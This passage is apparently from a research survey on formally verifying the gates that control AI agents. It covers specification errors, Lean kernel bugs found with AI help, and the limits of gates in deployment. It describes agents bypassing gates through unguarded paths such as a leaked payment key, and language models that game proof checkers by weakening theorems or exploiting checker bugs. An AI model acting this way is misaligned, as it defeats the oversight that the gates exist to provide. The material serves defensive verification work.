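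A ground robot may be programmed to drive forward until it detects an obstacle within a certain distance, then turn on the spot. A proof that it always switches from driving to turning at that distance concerns only the program's logic. To show that the robot doesn't hit the obstacle, someone also has to prove that the distance is greater than the robot needs to react and stop.

Proof is harder when a general-purpose model chooses the movements itself. In *LEASH*, Huang (2026) tested six such models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots. The tests included harmful requests, hazards that appeared during a task and malicious instructions. The models generally had high rates of harm. Huang then added gates that use images of the scene to review the task, each action and each irreversible operation. The gates reduced harm for all six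 models and largely preserved their ability to complete tasks.

Huang's gates are themselves AI models, so no theorem guarantees their verdicts. They can, however, judge dangers that nobody has expressed as a formula, such as a hand too close to a pan of hot oil. A robot could use both kinds of gate, with an AI model reviewing the task and a proved condition limiting the arm's speed according to its distance from the nearest person. The proof would then still hold if the AI gate made a mistake, provided that the distance measurement was correct. NVIDIA's OpenShell project, for which Watson described proofs about network permissions, took up the subject of robots in an August 2026 study titled *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?*

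## How are the specification and the proof produced and checked?

Every proof described so far starts from a formal specification, but organizations usually start with something looser, such as a policy manual or an insurer's billing guide. To get from such a document to a checked proof, someone has to choose the variables that make up the state, list the actions that can change them, write each rule as a condition on states or steps, find an invariant, and prove that every action preserves it. Software can check the proof but not whether the variables, actions and rules match the policy, so a mistake in any of them can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

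### From a billing guide to formal rules

Sterling uses a method called Ontology-First Agent Design. A human expert writes an ontology, which is a structured description of the things in a field, their properties and the processes they go through. A language model then turns the ontology into roles, rules and code. Sterling divides the work this way because, in the studies the paper cites, language models are worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning over existing ones.

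For the drug-test billing problem, the ontology describes a patient who goes through intake, an order, a test, a result and a claim. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. For each process, list the fields it reads or writes. This list is the process's footprint.
2. Group processes with similar footprints into roles, and let each role see only the fields its processes need. Here this gives a lab-order agent that sees the clinical reasons for tests, a billing agent that sees past claims, and a clinical agent that sees how long the patient has been abstinent.
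3. Write at least one invariant for each policy rule, and one for each precondition of a process, such as "no claim without a test result".
4. Compare the fields in each invariant with the roles. If one agent sees all of them, that agent can check the invariant. Otherwise the gate has to.

The limit on covered tests depends on both past claims and abstinence, so the last step assigns it to the gate. If the billing agent has a stale status after the patient's relapse on March 26, it still applies the limit of three definitive tests in 90 days instead of one every seven days. A test on March 26 then wrongly appears covered, although the patient already had one on March 23. Comparing footprints exposes this risk before anyone builds an agent.

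Sterling reports using ontologies to derive agents for seven different domains, but doesn't give an error rate for the derived rules.

### Rules that are too weak or too strong

Suppose the state contains the patient's status and the dates of all covered definitive tests. A first version of the stricter limit might be:

If the status is "0–30 days", all covered definitive tests are at least seven days apart.

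Once the clinical agent has recorded the positive result, this rule blocks the second test, which would come only three days after the first. But the rule depends on the status being correct. Sterling's domain stores the number of abstinent days and the status as separate fields, so a bug could produce a state with zero days and a status of "90+ days". The rule would then allow the second test. To prevent this, another invariant must require the status to match the number of days, and yet another must tie that number to the last positive result. These invariants serve the same purpose as the condition that the spent and remaining parts of a budget add up to $100,000.

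The same rule is also too strong. Suppose the patient had another covered definitive test on March 20, which the old status allowed. When the clinical agent tries to record the positive result on March 26, the new state would combine the status "0–30 days" with covered tests on March 20 and March 23, only three days apart, so the gate blocks the update that records the relapse. Because the old status stays in place, the gate then approves the test on March 26 as the third in 90 days, which is the billing error the rule was supposed to prevent.

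A better version stores, with each claim, the status that applied on the day of the test:

If a covered definitive test took place under the status "0–30 days", no other covered definitive test took place in the seven days before it.

Recording the relapse doesn't change any old claim, so the gate now accepts it and then rejects the new test. The author of the rule still has to decide whether "one every seven days" allows a patient tested on March 23 to have another covered test on March 30.

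Agentic Redux tests its rules on every proposed state, so nobody has to prove each one separately. A program that doesn't test its rules while running needs a proof that every action preserves every invariant. Sterling's other domain, software vulnerability disclosure, has 12 processes and nine invariants, which could mean 108 proof obligations.

### How much of the proving AI now does

Language models can now write proofs that would have taken experts years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

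The following month, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied Claude to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

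For each of the 239 OSS-Fuzz tests in the project, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Software could convert each test into a specification, a formal statement about all inputs, because the test already contains the code that passes an input to the library.

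The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

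These results have several limits:

- The main property doesn't require correct output. A library that returned an empty document for every XML file would satisfy it. The team did prove a stronger property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that it follows the published standard.
- Each proof covers only the functions that its test calls.
- The proofs concern a model of Linux running on RISC-V processors, while most PCs and servers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip notes that x86 instructions are much harder to model.

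The project's subject was ordinary software, not AI decision systems. A gate is also ordinary software, so the same methods could help verify one. But "the program never crashes" is a sensible requirement for almost any library, whereas the organization that uses the gate has to supply a spending limit or a billing rule.

Other projects differ in where the specification comes from. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) translates cryptographic Rust code into Lean with dedicated tools and states the goals using existing libraries of cryptographic definitions, so AI systems only have to find the proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) also has AI choose and write the specifications, with almost no human work. On three codebases, this produced more than 1,200 theorems and revealed bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems doesn't show whether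 they cover what the software's users need.

A proof can be valid even when the formal statement it proves is the wrong one. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released in October 2026 didn't state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. These errors occurred in mathematics, where the intended theorem is usually much clearer than a company policy.

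### The pipeline behind the PocketFlow proof

The containment theorem for language-model agents requires an abstract model, a concrete model, a policy for each and relations between them. Moon and Varshney had a pipeline of language models produce these for PocketFlow. It has seven phases:

1. Map the agent's graph and list what has to hold along each edge.
2. Describe the interface of each node, meaning the types of data it accepts and returns.
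3. Write a specification for each path through the graph, including the policy, the relations and the invariant.
4. Test whether the specification is meaningful.
5. Run Dafny on the proof.
6. If Dafny fails, classify the problem as an unproved obligation, a missing hint or a modeling error.
7. Repair the proof and return to phase 4, up to a fixed number of times.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the writing and reasoning. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, on two agents. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. Dafny checks each path in seconds, so nearly all the effort went into producing the specification and proof.

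The repair phase may change only the proof file. This restriction matters because a language model that gets credit for finishing a proof can succeed by weakening the theorem (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). For example, it could replace "the total never exceeds $100,000" with "no single purchase exceeds $100,000".

A specification can also be too weak if its author copies it from the code. Suppose a bug makes a budget gate compare each purchase, rather than the total, with the limit. An author who reads the code might describe that behavior as the rule, and Dafny would then prove that the buggy gate follows it. In Moon and Varshney's pipeline, the language model therefore writes the property using only the interface description and a human-supplied template, without access to the implementation. A later step has access to the code and builds the formal models, but can't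 change the property.

Moon and Varshney express this separation, which they call an information barrier, as an equation:

MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much information one thing gives about another. P is the property, I the implementation, R the interface description and template, and θ the language model's learned numbers. The equation means that, given R and θ, P gives no further information about I. But θ may contain information about I, because PocketFlow's code is public and may have been in the language model's training data. The barrier is probably more reliable for private code.

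### Testing a specification by damaging it

Phase 4 consists of three checks:

- Resolution: Dafny must be able to read the specification and confirm that its types match, within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: software replaces the invariant with the bare requirement that the state is well formed, and deletes the body of each proof. Dafny must now reject the result.
- Discrimination: a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Dafny must reject this version too.

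For the budget gate, the vacuity check might replace "the spent and remaining amounts add up to $100,000" with "both amounts are numbers". If Dafny could still prove the theorem, the theorem wouldn't depend on the gate keeping accurate totals. The discrimination check might introduce an error that confuses dollars with cents in the relation between the abstract and concrete models. A specification that allows this error can't be used to tell a correct gate from a broken one.

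Mutation testing, the deliberate introduction of mistakes, can show that a specification is too weak, but only for the mistakes someone tries. Moon and Varshney mutate only the proof file, so if the policy omits a rule about email, no mutation will reveal the omission.

### A rule about a field that stays empty

Moon and Varshney tested what the information barrier contributes by running the pipeline with and without it on both agents, one that reads files and one that answers questions using documents it looks up.

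For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference to the specification. The template already had fields for everything the policy needed to restrict. Without the barrier, the specification gained an extra condition about the history, a more specific starting state and some comments citing lines of code, but it was still meaningful. The runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens.

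The template had no matching fields for the document agent. With the barrier, the language model used one of the template's fields as a stand-in for the agent's own data, so the rule still restricted something. Without the barrier, the model could detect that the field didn't fit the code, and it left the field empty.

To see why this is a problem, suppose the field is a list L of the sources the agent has opened, and the rule is:

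For every x in L, x is on the list of permitted sources.

If no step adds anything to L, the rule is true in every reachable state. The agent could open any source without breaking the rule, because it records its real activity somewhere else. Dafny correctly proved a rule of this kind, and all three checks passed.

The checks damage the part of the proof that covers the system's shared structure, such as how the models' steps match, and require the proof to fail as a result. That part was meaningful, so the proof failed and the checks passed. They missed the empty rule because it was a separate consequence that did not depend on the invariant.

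Moon and Varshney propose also checking that, for every rule, some reachable state has an entry in the field the rule restricts. A model checker could do this by looking for a run in which L is not empty. For the document agent, it would find none, so the designers would know the rule was vacuous.

Even that check wouldn't show that a stand-in is suitable. PocketFlow's file rule tests whether a path starts with the name of the workspace folder. If a document search replaced the path, the field would no longer be empty, but comparing the search with a folder name might make no sense. A person would still need to review the match. The experiment covered only two agents, so it shows that a rule can become vacuous without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens.

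### An exception that never applies

A vacuous part can also hide inside an otherwise useful set of rules. Sterling's rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities include these two, in simplified form:

- Patch rule: nobody may disclose a vulnerability before a fix is out, unless it is already public or the embargo deadline has passed without a fix.
- Embargo rule: nobody may disclose a vulnerability before the later of two events, the release of a fix and the embargo deadline, unless it is already public.

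If the maintainer never releases a fix, the later of the two events never happens. Read literally, the embargo rule then forbids disclosure indefinitely, even though the patch rule has an exception for this case. A maintainer could therefore keep a vulnerability secret by not releasing a fix. The working code may handle this correctly, because a separate setting controls the embargo terms.

A solver can reveal this conflict, but the Invariant Preservation theorem can't, because the gate enforces both rules perfectly. The solver would check whether any disclosure satisfies both rules when the vulnerability isn't public, the deadline has passed and there is no fix. A result of "unsat" would show that the exception has no effect. People can run the same check on every exception in a policy.

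### How often formal specifications are wrong

Most measurements concern mathematics and code instead of written policies. Tolmach and Klaus report two results in which specifications passed a software check far more often than they were right, and Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, provide similar figures for verified programs:

| Task | Passed the software check | Passed a test of meaning |
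|---|---|---|
| Stating graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% compiled | 60.5% were faithful |
| Modeling existing systems in TLA+ | nearly 100% had valid syntax | about 46% conformance to the code |
| Simple Rust programs (MBPP-Rust) | all those counted | 88.5% passed hidden tests |
| Harder Rust programs (VeriContest) | all those counted | 85.2% passed hidden tests |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. A verified Rust program can also fail a hidden test for reasons other than a bad specification, such as an error in the test. Still, in each case the number of results that passed a software check was a misleading measure of how many were right.

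In one of the TLA+ attempts, researchers asked Claude to model the code of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

Written policies may be harder to translate than mathematical statements or programs, which are already precise. Language models made few mistakes in formalizing the factual claims in Ren's experiments, but those claims were simpler. Measured accuracy also depends on who judges correctness. ScienceToStartup, summarizing a 2026 test on a benchmark of Lean programs, reports that 98.8% of Claude's specifications were "arguably valid". The benchmark's own scoring accepted 81.3% on the part of the benchmark that had no errors.

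Errors can be as small as one boundary case. In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, a language model required a number k to be less than the number of distinct elements in a list, but the correct condition also allowed k to equal that number. The same kind of error could decide whether an insurer covers a test on the seventh day.

A language model can also add an assumption that makes a statement vacuously true. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. A solver can catch such errors by checking whether anything satisfies the assumptions.

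A program can pass verification even when its specification requires very little. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method in which Claude writes Dafny code that software then converts into Python. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes what the result must be. For the programs without one, Dafny had mainly shown that they were well formed and would terminate.

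Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the other 98.1% are not necessarily vacuous. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful without a separate definition. Conversely, a program can refer to a definition called "correct" that is always true. Their check takes less than ten milliseconds and can find missing references, but its results are weak evidence of a specification's quality.

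### What people can catch by reviewing the rules

People can review the rules because they are usually much shorter than the proofs. A security expert can read Sterling's nine disclosure rules in a few minutes, while 180 million lines of Rocq are too many for anyone to read.

If a language model has derived the rules, Sterling suggests that a human reviewer follow the patient or the vulnerability through its life cycle. At each transition, the reviewer looks for a change that the policy forbids but no rule blocks. For instance, AHCCCS doesn't allow a clinic to confirm one preliminary test with another. A reviewer who reaches the order stage and finds no rule against this can add one and repeat the derivation.

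This review helps the reviewer find missing rules, but the reviewer can still overlook rules that block too much. The early version of the drug-test limit, which stopped the clinical agent from recording a relapse, would pass if the reviewer looked only for forbidden changes. The reviewer should therefore also check, at every transition, that each legitimate change can still go through.

*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) discusses a reasonable-looking specification for a sorting program and warns that even a careful reader can miss subtle gaps. It proposes testing the specification on small cases, for example by checking that the numbers 3, 1, 2 lead to the result 1, 2, 3. If the specification is too weak to guarantee that result, the test makes the gap obvious.

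Testing a specification on wrong answers can also show that it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only a result of at least zero. For the list 5, 3, 7, the specification accepts the wrong answer 0, so this one test reveals the problem. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of PBT for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that a related method, testing specifications on many generated cases, showed that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak.

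Language models can take part in the review, but in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. For a policy, the people who know it best may be more useful, even if they can't read formulas. A billing expert could judge cases like these, all for a patient who had been abstinent for more than 90 days:

| Earlier covered definitive tests | What happens on March 26 | Expected result |
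|---|---|---|
| March 23 | No positive result, and the clinic orders a definitive test | covered |
| March 23 | A preliminary test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test | not covered |
| March 20 and March 23 | A preliminary test detects opioids | the gate records the relapse |

The early version of the rule gives the right answer in the first two rows and fails the last one.

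## Does the proof hold for the system that actually runs?

A proof about a gate concerns a mathematical model, while the money, files and machines that the gate protects are in the real world. Kang and Kim identify four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees anything about the deployed system:

- The checker is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs.
- The theory is consistent, so its axioms don't lead to a contradiction.
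- The definitions are adequate, so the formal statement means what people intended. A wrong specification violates this condition.
- The model fits the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model can't.

The proof depends on all four conditions but doesn't establish any of them. A proof in pure mathematics depends only on the first three, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't have to match a deployed system. Many proofs can share a checker, a theory and a library of definitions, but someone has to compare the model with the real system again for each deployment. Attackers will look for any difference between the model and the system.

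### Errors in Lean's kernel

The proofs about Tether, Agenra and PerMIT all rely on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five soundness errors that AI systems had helped to find. Each error could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

The best-known case concerned the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no skipped steps. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it got past both:

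1. When Lean's kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped parameters that the type's fields didn't mention, without checking them first. A malformed expression in that position could lead to a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows.
2. Nanoda did check that position, but a week-old version had an unrelated error in how it checked expressions that read one field of a record.
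3. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that Lean never inspected.

An honest author would be very unlikely to trigger this error by accident, because Lean's usual front end catches the malformed expression. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could reach the error. But a language model that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof may find the error while searching for anything that passes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, therefore recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code. It notes that for many of the proofs OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet run these tests systematically.

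The errors differ in how easily someone could exploit them. According to Lean's release notes for 22 July, exploiting an error found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. That error didn't affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but the Collatz error did, according to Lean's notes for 28 July. Adversarial testing with AI revealed the remaining three errors, which Lean's developers fixed in September.

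Errors outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in Lean's function for extracting parts of a text. The function malfunctioned when asked for one byte at an extremely large position, and Lean 4.33.1 displayed blue checkmarks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel's rules were correct, but the checker also depends on the software that runs it and reports its results.

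### Checking a proof with several kernels

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to check a proof more than once. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command, "lake check", that exports a finished proof and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox, so a malicious program cannot interfere with the kernel from within the same process. A stricter mode also checks the proof with four other kernels, including nanoda.

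One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. If set theory is consistent, the proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Con-leche could still give a wrong answer because of an error in Lean's compiler or runtime, the software that translates and runs con-leche's code. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron would probably reject a bogus proof that exploited an error in Lean's compiler, because Rust has a different compiler and runtime.

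In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is sceptical of independent checkers, knowing of no case in which one caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Paulson adds that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness errors too. A later case supports Paulson's scepticism about checkers. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda also accepted a bogus proof based on another kernel error. However, Kumar's disproof needed two unrelated errors, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Using several up-to-date checkers makes a false proof harder to construct, although checkers with similar designs may share mistakes.

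Dafny, which Moon and Varshney used for PocketFlow, has no small kernel of this kind. Users have to trust the whole verifier, including the solver and the translation into formulas. Even so, kernel errors are probably a minor risk for most gates. A false proof is accepted only if it triggers a kernel error in a precise way, whereas a simple oversight can leave a model that doesn't fit the deployed system.

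### Consistent theories and consistent assumptions

If a consistent theory proves that a program has a safety property, then the program has it. Suppose a theory proves that a program never violates its specification, but some input leads to a violation after 500 steps. Running the program for 500 steps is a finite calculation, so the theory can also prove that the violation occurs, which makes the theory inconsistent.

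By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove the first theory consistent, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. Kang and Kim still consider safety proofs worthwhile because they replace a separate unproved safety claim for each program with a single claim, that the underlying theory is consistent, which mathematicians have studied for a century.

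Theorems about AI systems usually add assumptions to the underlying theory, and these can contradict each other even if that theory is consistent. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026), which presents a method for combining proofs about many components, gives the example of assuming both that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority and that an interface rule lets the agent remove every means of revocation. If the two assumptions conflict, any conclusion follows from them, so the theorem is valid but useless. A solver may be able to rule out such a contradiction, but it can't show that the deployed system satisfies the assumptions.

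### One path around the gate

The most important assumption about a deployed gate is effect exclusivity, that every effect available to the AI passes through the gate.

Suppose the budget gate has approved agent A's $45,000 purchase, and the server stores a payment key in a configuration file that agent B can read. B uses the key to pay $60,000 directly. The gate's recorded total is still $45,000, so its invariant holds and the proof is still valid, but the company has spent $105,000.

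A single unguarded path removes the whole guarantee. The proof makes no assumption about what the AI will propose, so it gives no reason to expect the AI to avoid that path. If 99 of 100 payment routes go through the gate, an agent can use the remaining one every time. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began with a path that the monitor didn't control.

Checking for such paths can be as hard as the original problem. If there are only a few and someone can list them all, an engineer can inspect each one, and the remaining risk is that the list is incomplete. Otherwise, as Kang and Kim point out, "no other path exists" is itself a claim about infinitely many cases, which passing tests can't establish.

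Moon and Varshney list several kinds of path that their theorem doesn't cover:

- Python code that the agent can call directly
- functions written in other programming languages
- access to files or the network that the process has by default
- bugs in the Python runtime or the operating system

They recommend running the verified gate inside a sandbox, which can limit the damage if an agent gets around the gate. Ordinary sandboxes are not verified, and they depend on the operating system. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Another safeguard is to give only the executor the necessary passwords and keys, as in Rhodes and Kang's lemma about credentials.

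The gate can also miss an effect of a tool call that it checks. In Agenra, developers declare each tool's effects, and the gate checks the declared effects against the agent's permissions. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had. The gate correctly approved the declared effects, which let the tool perform a deletion that nobody had declared.

### Stale and false inputs

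Even if every effect goes through the gate, the gate may be using false information. Agenra can require an email to go to the address that a company directory lists for Alice. If an attacker has changed the directory, the gate follows its rule and sends the email to the attacker.

Adding another checker doesn't help much if both checkers get their information from the same place. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to a database's structure that requires approval. Someone revokes the approval, but a cached copy still shows it as valid. The agent reads the cached copy and proposes the change. Two language models then check the proposal against the same copy, and both approve it.

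Zheng and colleagues measured this effect in simulated tasks such as restarting jobs, changing access rights and deleting files. Two checks had to approve each proposal. The first always used information from the same underlying source as the agent. The second used either that source or an independent one, and either the same language model or a different one. The table shows how many of the 849 unsafe proposals in the test set passed both checks:

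| Models used for the two checks | Second check uses the shared source | Second check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source therefore helped much more than changing the model. The difference was largest when only the shared source was out of date. In those cases, an independent source reduced the approval rate of unsafe proposals for two different models from 81.7% to 7.3%. When every source was unreliable, the same combination still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals.

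The checkers were small models with about four billion parameters, so a stronger model might have much lower error rates. But no model can detect from an old record alone that someone has since revoked an approval. The benefit of an independent source also depends on how well the checker can use it. In another test, on questions about financial tables, one model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of unsafe answers when given the corrupted table and 20% when given a correct one.

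Zheng and colleagues also tried giving better information to the agent rather than to the gate. They showed the agent the independent source and let it revise each of 192 unsafe proposals once. After revision, 69.8% were still unsafe, so better information didn't remove the need for a gate.

The specification of a formally verified gate should therefore include the source and age of each input. Gopinath proposes classifying each assumption as established, violated or unknown, using "unknown" when evidence is missing or stale. The fallback must not depend on the assumption that failed. For instance, switching to a backup ledger doesn't help if the backup copies its data from the same faulty database.

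### Concurrency, crashes and hardware faults

Information that is correct when the gate checks it can be wrong a moment later. Many proofs exclude this problem by treating the check and the effect as one step, or by assuming that the system handles one call at a time. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues enforce the one-call assumption with a lock, which prevents a second call from starting until the gate has processed the result of the first. But the lock doesn't stop other programs from changing the same data.

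To test this case, Zheng and colleagues ran 216 episodes with a real database. In 36 of them, a second program changed the data after the last check but before the action. The gates handled these 36 episodes as follows:

| Type of gate | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Language models check the proposal, with or without an independent source | 12 |
| Fixed rules check some of the conditions in a separate step | 16 |
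| The same rules run inside the database transaction that makes the change | 9 |
| Rules for all the conditions run inside that transaction | 0 |

A database transaction makes several operations take effect together, so no other program can change the data between the check and the action, as the proofs assume. The nine unsafe actions in the third row all involved conditions that the rules didn't cover. The gate in the last row allowed no unsafe actions in the 216 episodes and safely completed 81% of the tasks, at least as many as any other gate.

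The researchers forced the second program to act at the worst moment, so these results don't show how often such conflicts happen in practice. With random delays, the data changed between the check and the action in four of 20 episodes, and three of those led to unsafe actions.

Lost connections can also cause duplicate payments. If a service makes a payment but the connection fails before it can reply, the agent has no confirmation and may retry. A second payment could bring the real total to $90,000 while the gate's record shows one purchase of $45,000. To prevent such repeats, each request in the database study had a unique identifier. The service recognised all 96 repeated requests and returned the stored reply without repeating the action.

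Hardware faults are harder to rule out. Computers store numbers in binary, and changing one bit of 45,000 can turn it into 12,232. If this happens to the recorded total after A's purchase, the gate adds B's $60,000 purchase, gets $72,232, and approves the purchase. The proof doesn't cover this run because no step in the model changes the total this way. Moon and Varshney exclude hardware faults, as did the proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Memory that detects and corrects errors makes such faults less likely.

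### From the proof to running code

The software around a verified component can also be faulty. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three systems with machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or caused wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and other outside software, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools.

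Compiling the verified source is one way to narrow the gap. Moon and Varshney wrote an executable version of their gate in Dafny, proved that it follows the concrete model, and used Dafny to translate it into Python. This avoids the mistakes a programmer might make when rewriting the gate by hand. Users still have to trust Dafny's compiler and the code that turns a language model's text into an action. Python doesn't enforce Dafny's types, so if the conversion code passed text where the gate requires a number, the proof wouldn't cover what happened next.

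Agenra takes a similar approach with Lean. Its gate runs compiled versions of the same functions that the proofs are about. An unverified layer of Python code translates policies, passes each call to the gate and runs the tool. This layer must run exactly the call that the gate approved. The theorems would all still hold if it submitted Alice's address for approval and then sent the email to someone else.

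Developers can also use extraction, in which a proof assistant such as Rocq turns definitions used in proofs into ordinary programs. McCann uses this method to produce the OCaml code that makes governance decisions in Mashin, the rest of which runs on the Erlang virtual machine. Users must trust the extraction tool, the OCaml compiler, the connection between the two languages, the virtual machine and the operating system. Extraction doesn't remove a proof's assumptions, so McCann's tamper-detection theorems still don't apply to the hash function in the extracted code.

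### McCann's tests of the runtime

When a runtime already exists in another language, developers can test whether it behaves like the formal specification. McCann translated the Rocq specification by hand into a 148-line reference program in Elixir, the language of Mashin's runtime. Software then generated random sequences of directives, trust levels and permissions, and compared the reference program's decisions with the runtime's. McCann tested seven properties with 10,000 random inputs each and reports no disagreements in the final version.

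An earlier version failed on the 188th input, a request to run a shell command at a trust level called "tested". The specification allowed the command, but the runtime rejected it because it checked for a permission called "compute.exec", and its list of permissions contained only "compute.code.execute". The unit tests had missed the mismatch because each part worked on its own.

This fault made the runtime too strict, so it didn't permit anything unsafe. McCann fixed it by adding the missing permission, which allowed "tested" code to run shell commands. The tests treat the specification as correct, so if the specification had been too permissive, changing the runtime to match it would have made the runtime less safe.

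McCann's paper is inconsistent about what the tests covered. The abstract and method description describe a comparison with the running system, but the limitations paragraph describes one between the Rocq model and the reference program, "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the Erlang virtual machine). The fault on the 188th input was in the runtime's list of permissions, which suggests the tests exercised at least part of the runtime. Either way, nobody has proved that the hand-written reference program matches the Rocq specification.

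If 10,000 independent random tests find no failure, the failure rate for inputs of that kind is probably below about 0.03%. That is useful evidence against common mistakes, but an agent that searches for a weakness doesn't choose its inputs at random. McCann compares the method with the work on seL4, although the seL4 team went further and proved that their C code follows its specification.

### What recent projects check

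Recent projects differ in how closely they connect their proofs to the code that runs:

| Project | What it proves | Main assumptions | Is the match with the code checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow (Moon and Varshney) | Every modeled event obeys the file, tool and step rules | Effect exclusivity; correct Dafny tools and conversion code | Partly: proof for the Dafny source, tests for the compiled Python |
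| Mashin (McCann) | Governed programs satisfy gov_safe, and refused directives have no effects | The runtime follows the model; no hidden effects | Partly: random tests and some extracted code |
| Agenra (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues) | Allowed calls stay within their permissions, and certified changes preserve workflows | One call at a time; accurate tool declarations; correct Python layer | Yes for the Lean functions, no for the Python layer |
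| *PerMIT* | Untrusted memory affects sensitive actions only after confirmation | Correct source labels; unaltered stored data; accurate displays | No: the proof covers only runs that follow the modeled interface |
| Nested components (Gopinath) | If every part meets its local rules, the whole system meets its specification | The parts and the coordinating software meet those rules | No: left for future work |
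| Con-leche and con-ron (de Moura) | Everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory | Consistent set theory; correct compilers and runtimes | Yes for the source code, including the Rust version |

The confirmation step in PerMIT relies on an assumption outside the proof, that the screen shows the same text the system stores. A person or a language model approves the exact text on the screen, and the theorem then treats that text as trusted. If the screen showed one payment address and the system stored another, the approval would apply to an address the reviewer never saw. The theorem also treats a false statement as trusted once the reviewer approves it, because "trusted" refers to where the text came from and who authorized it.

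A proof about compiled code would correspond more closely to the system that runs. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries cover the machine instructions, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The same approach could work for a gate, but it would still depend on accurate models of the processor and operating system, and on nothing being able to bypass the gate.

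## Which properties are out of reach of these proofs?

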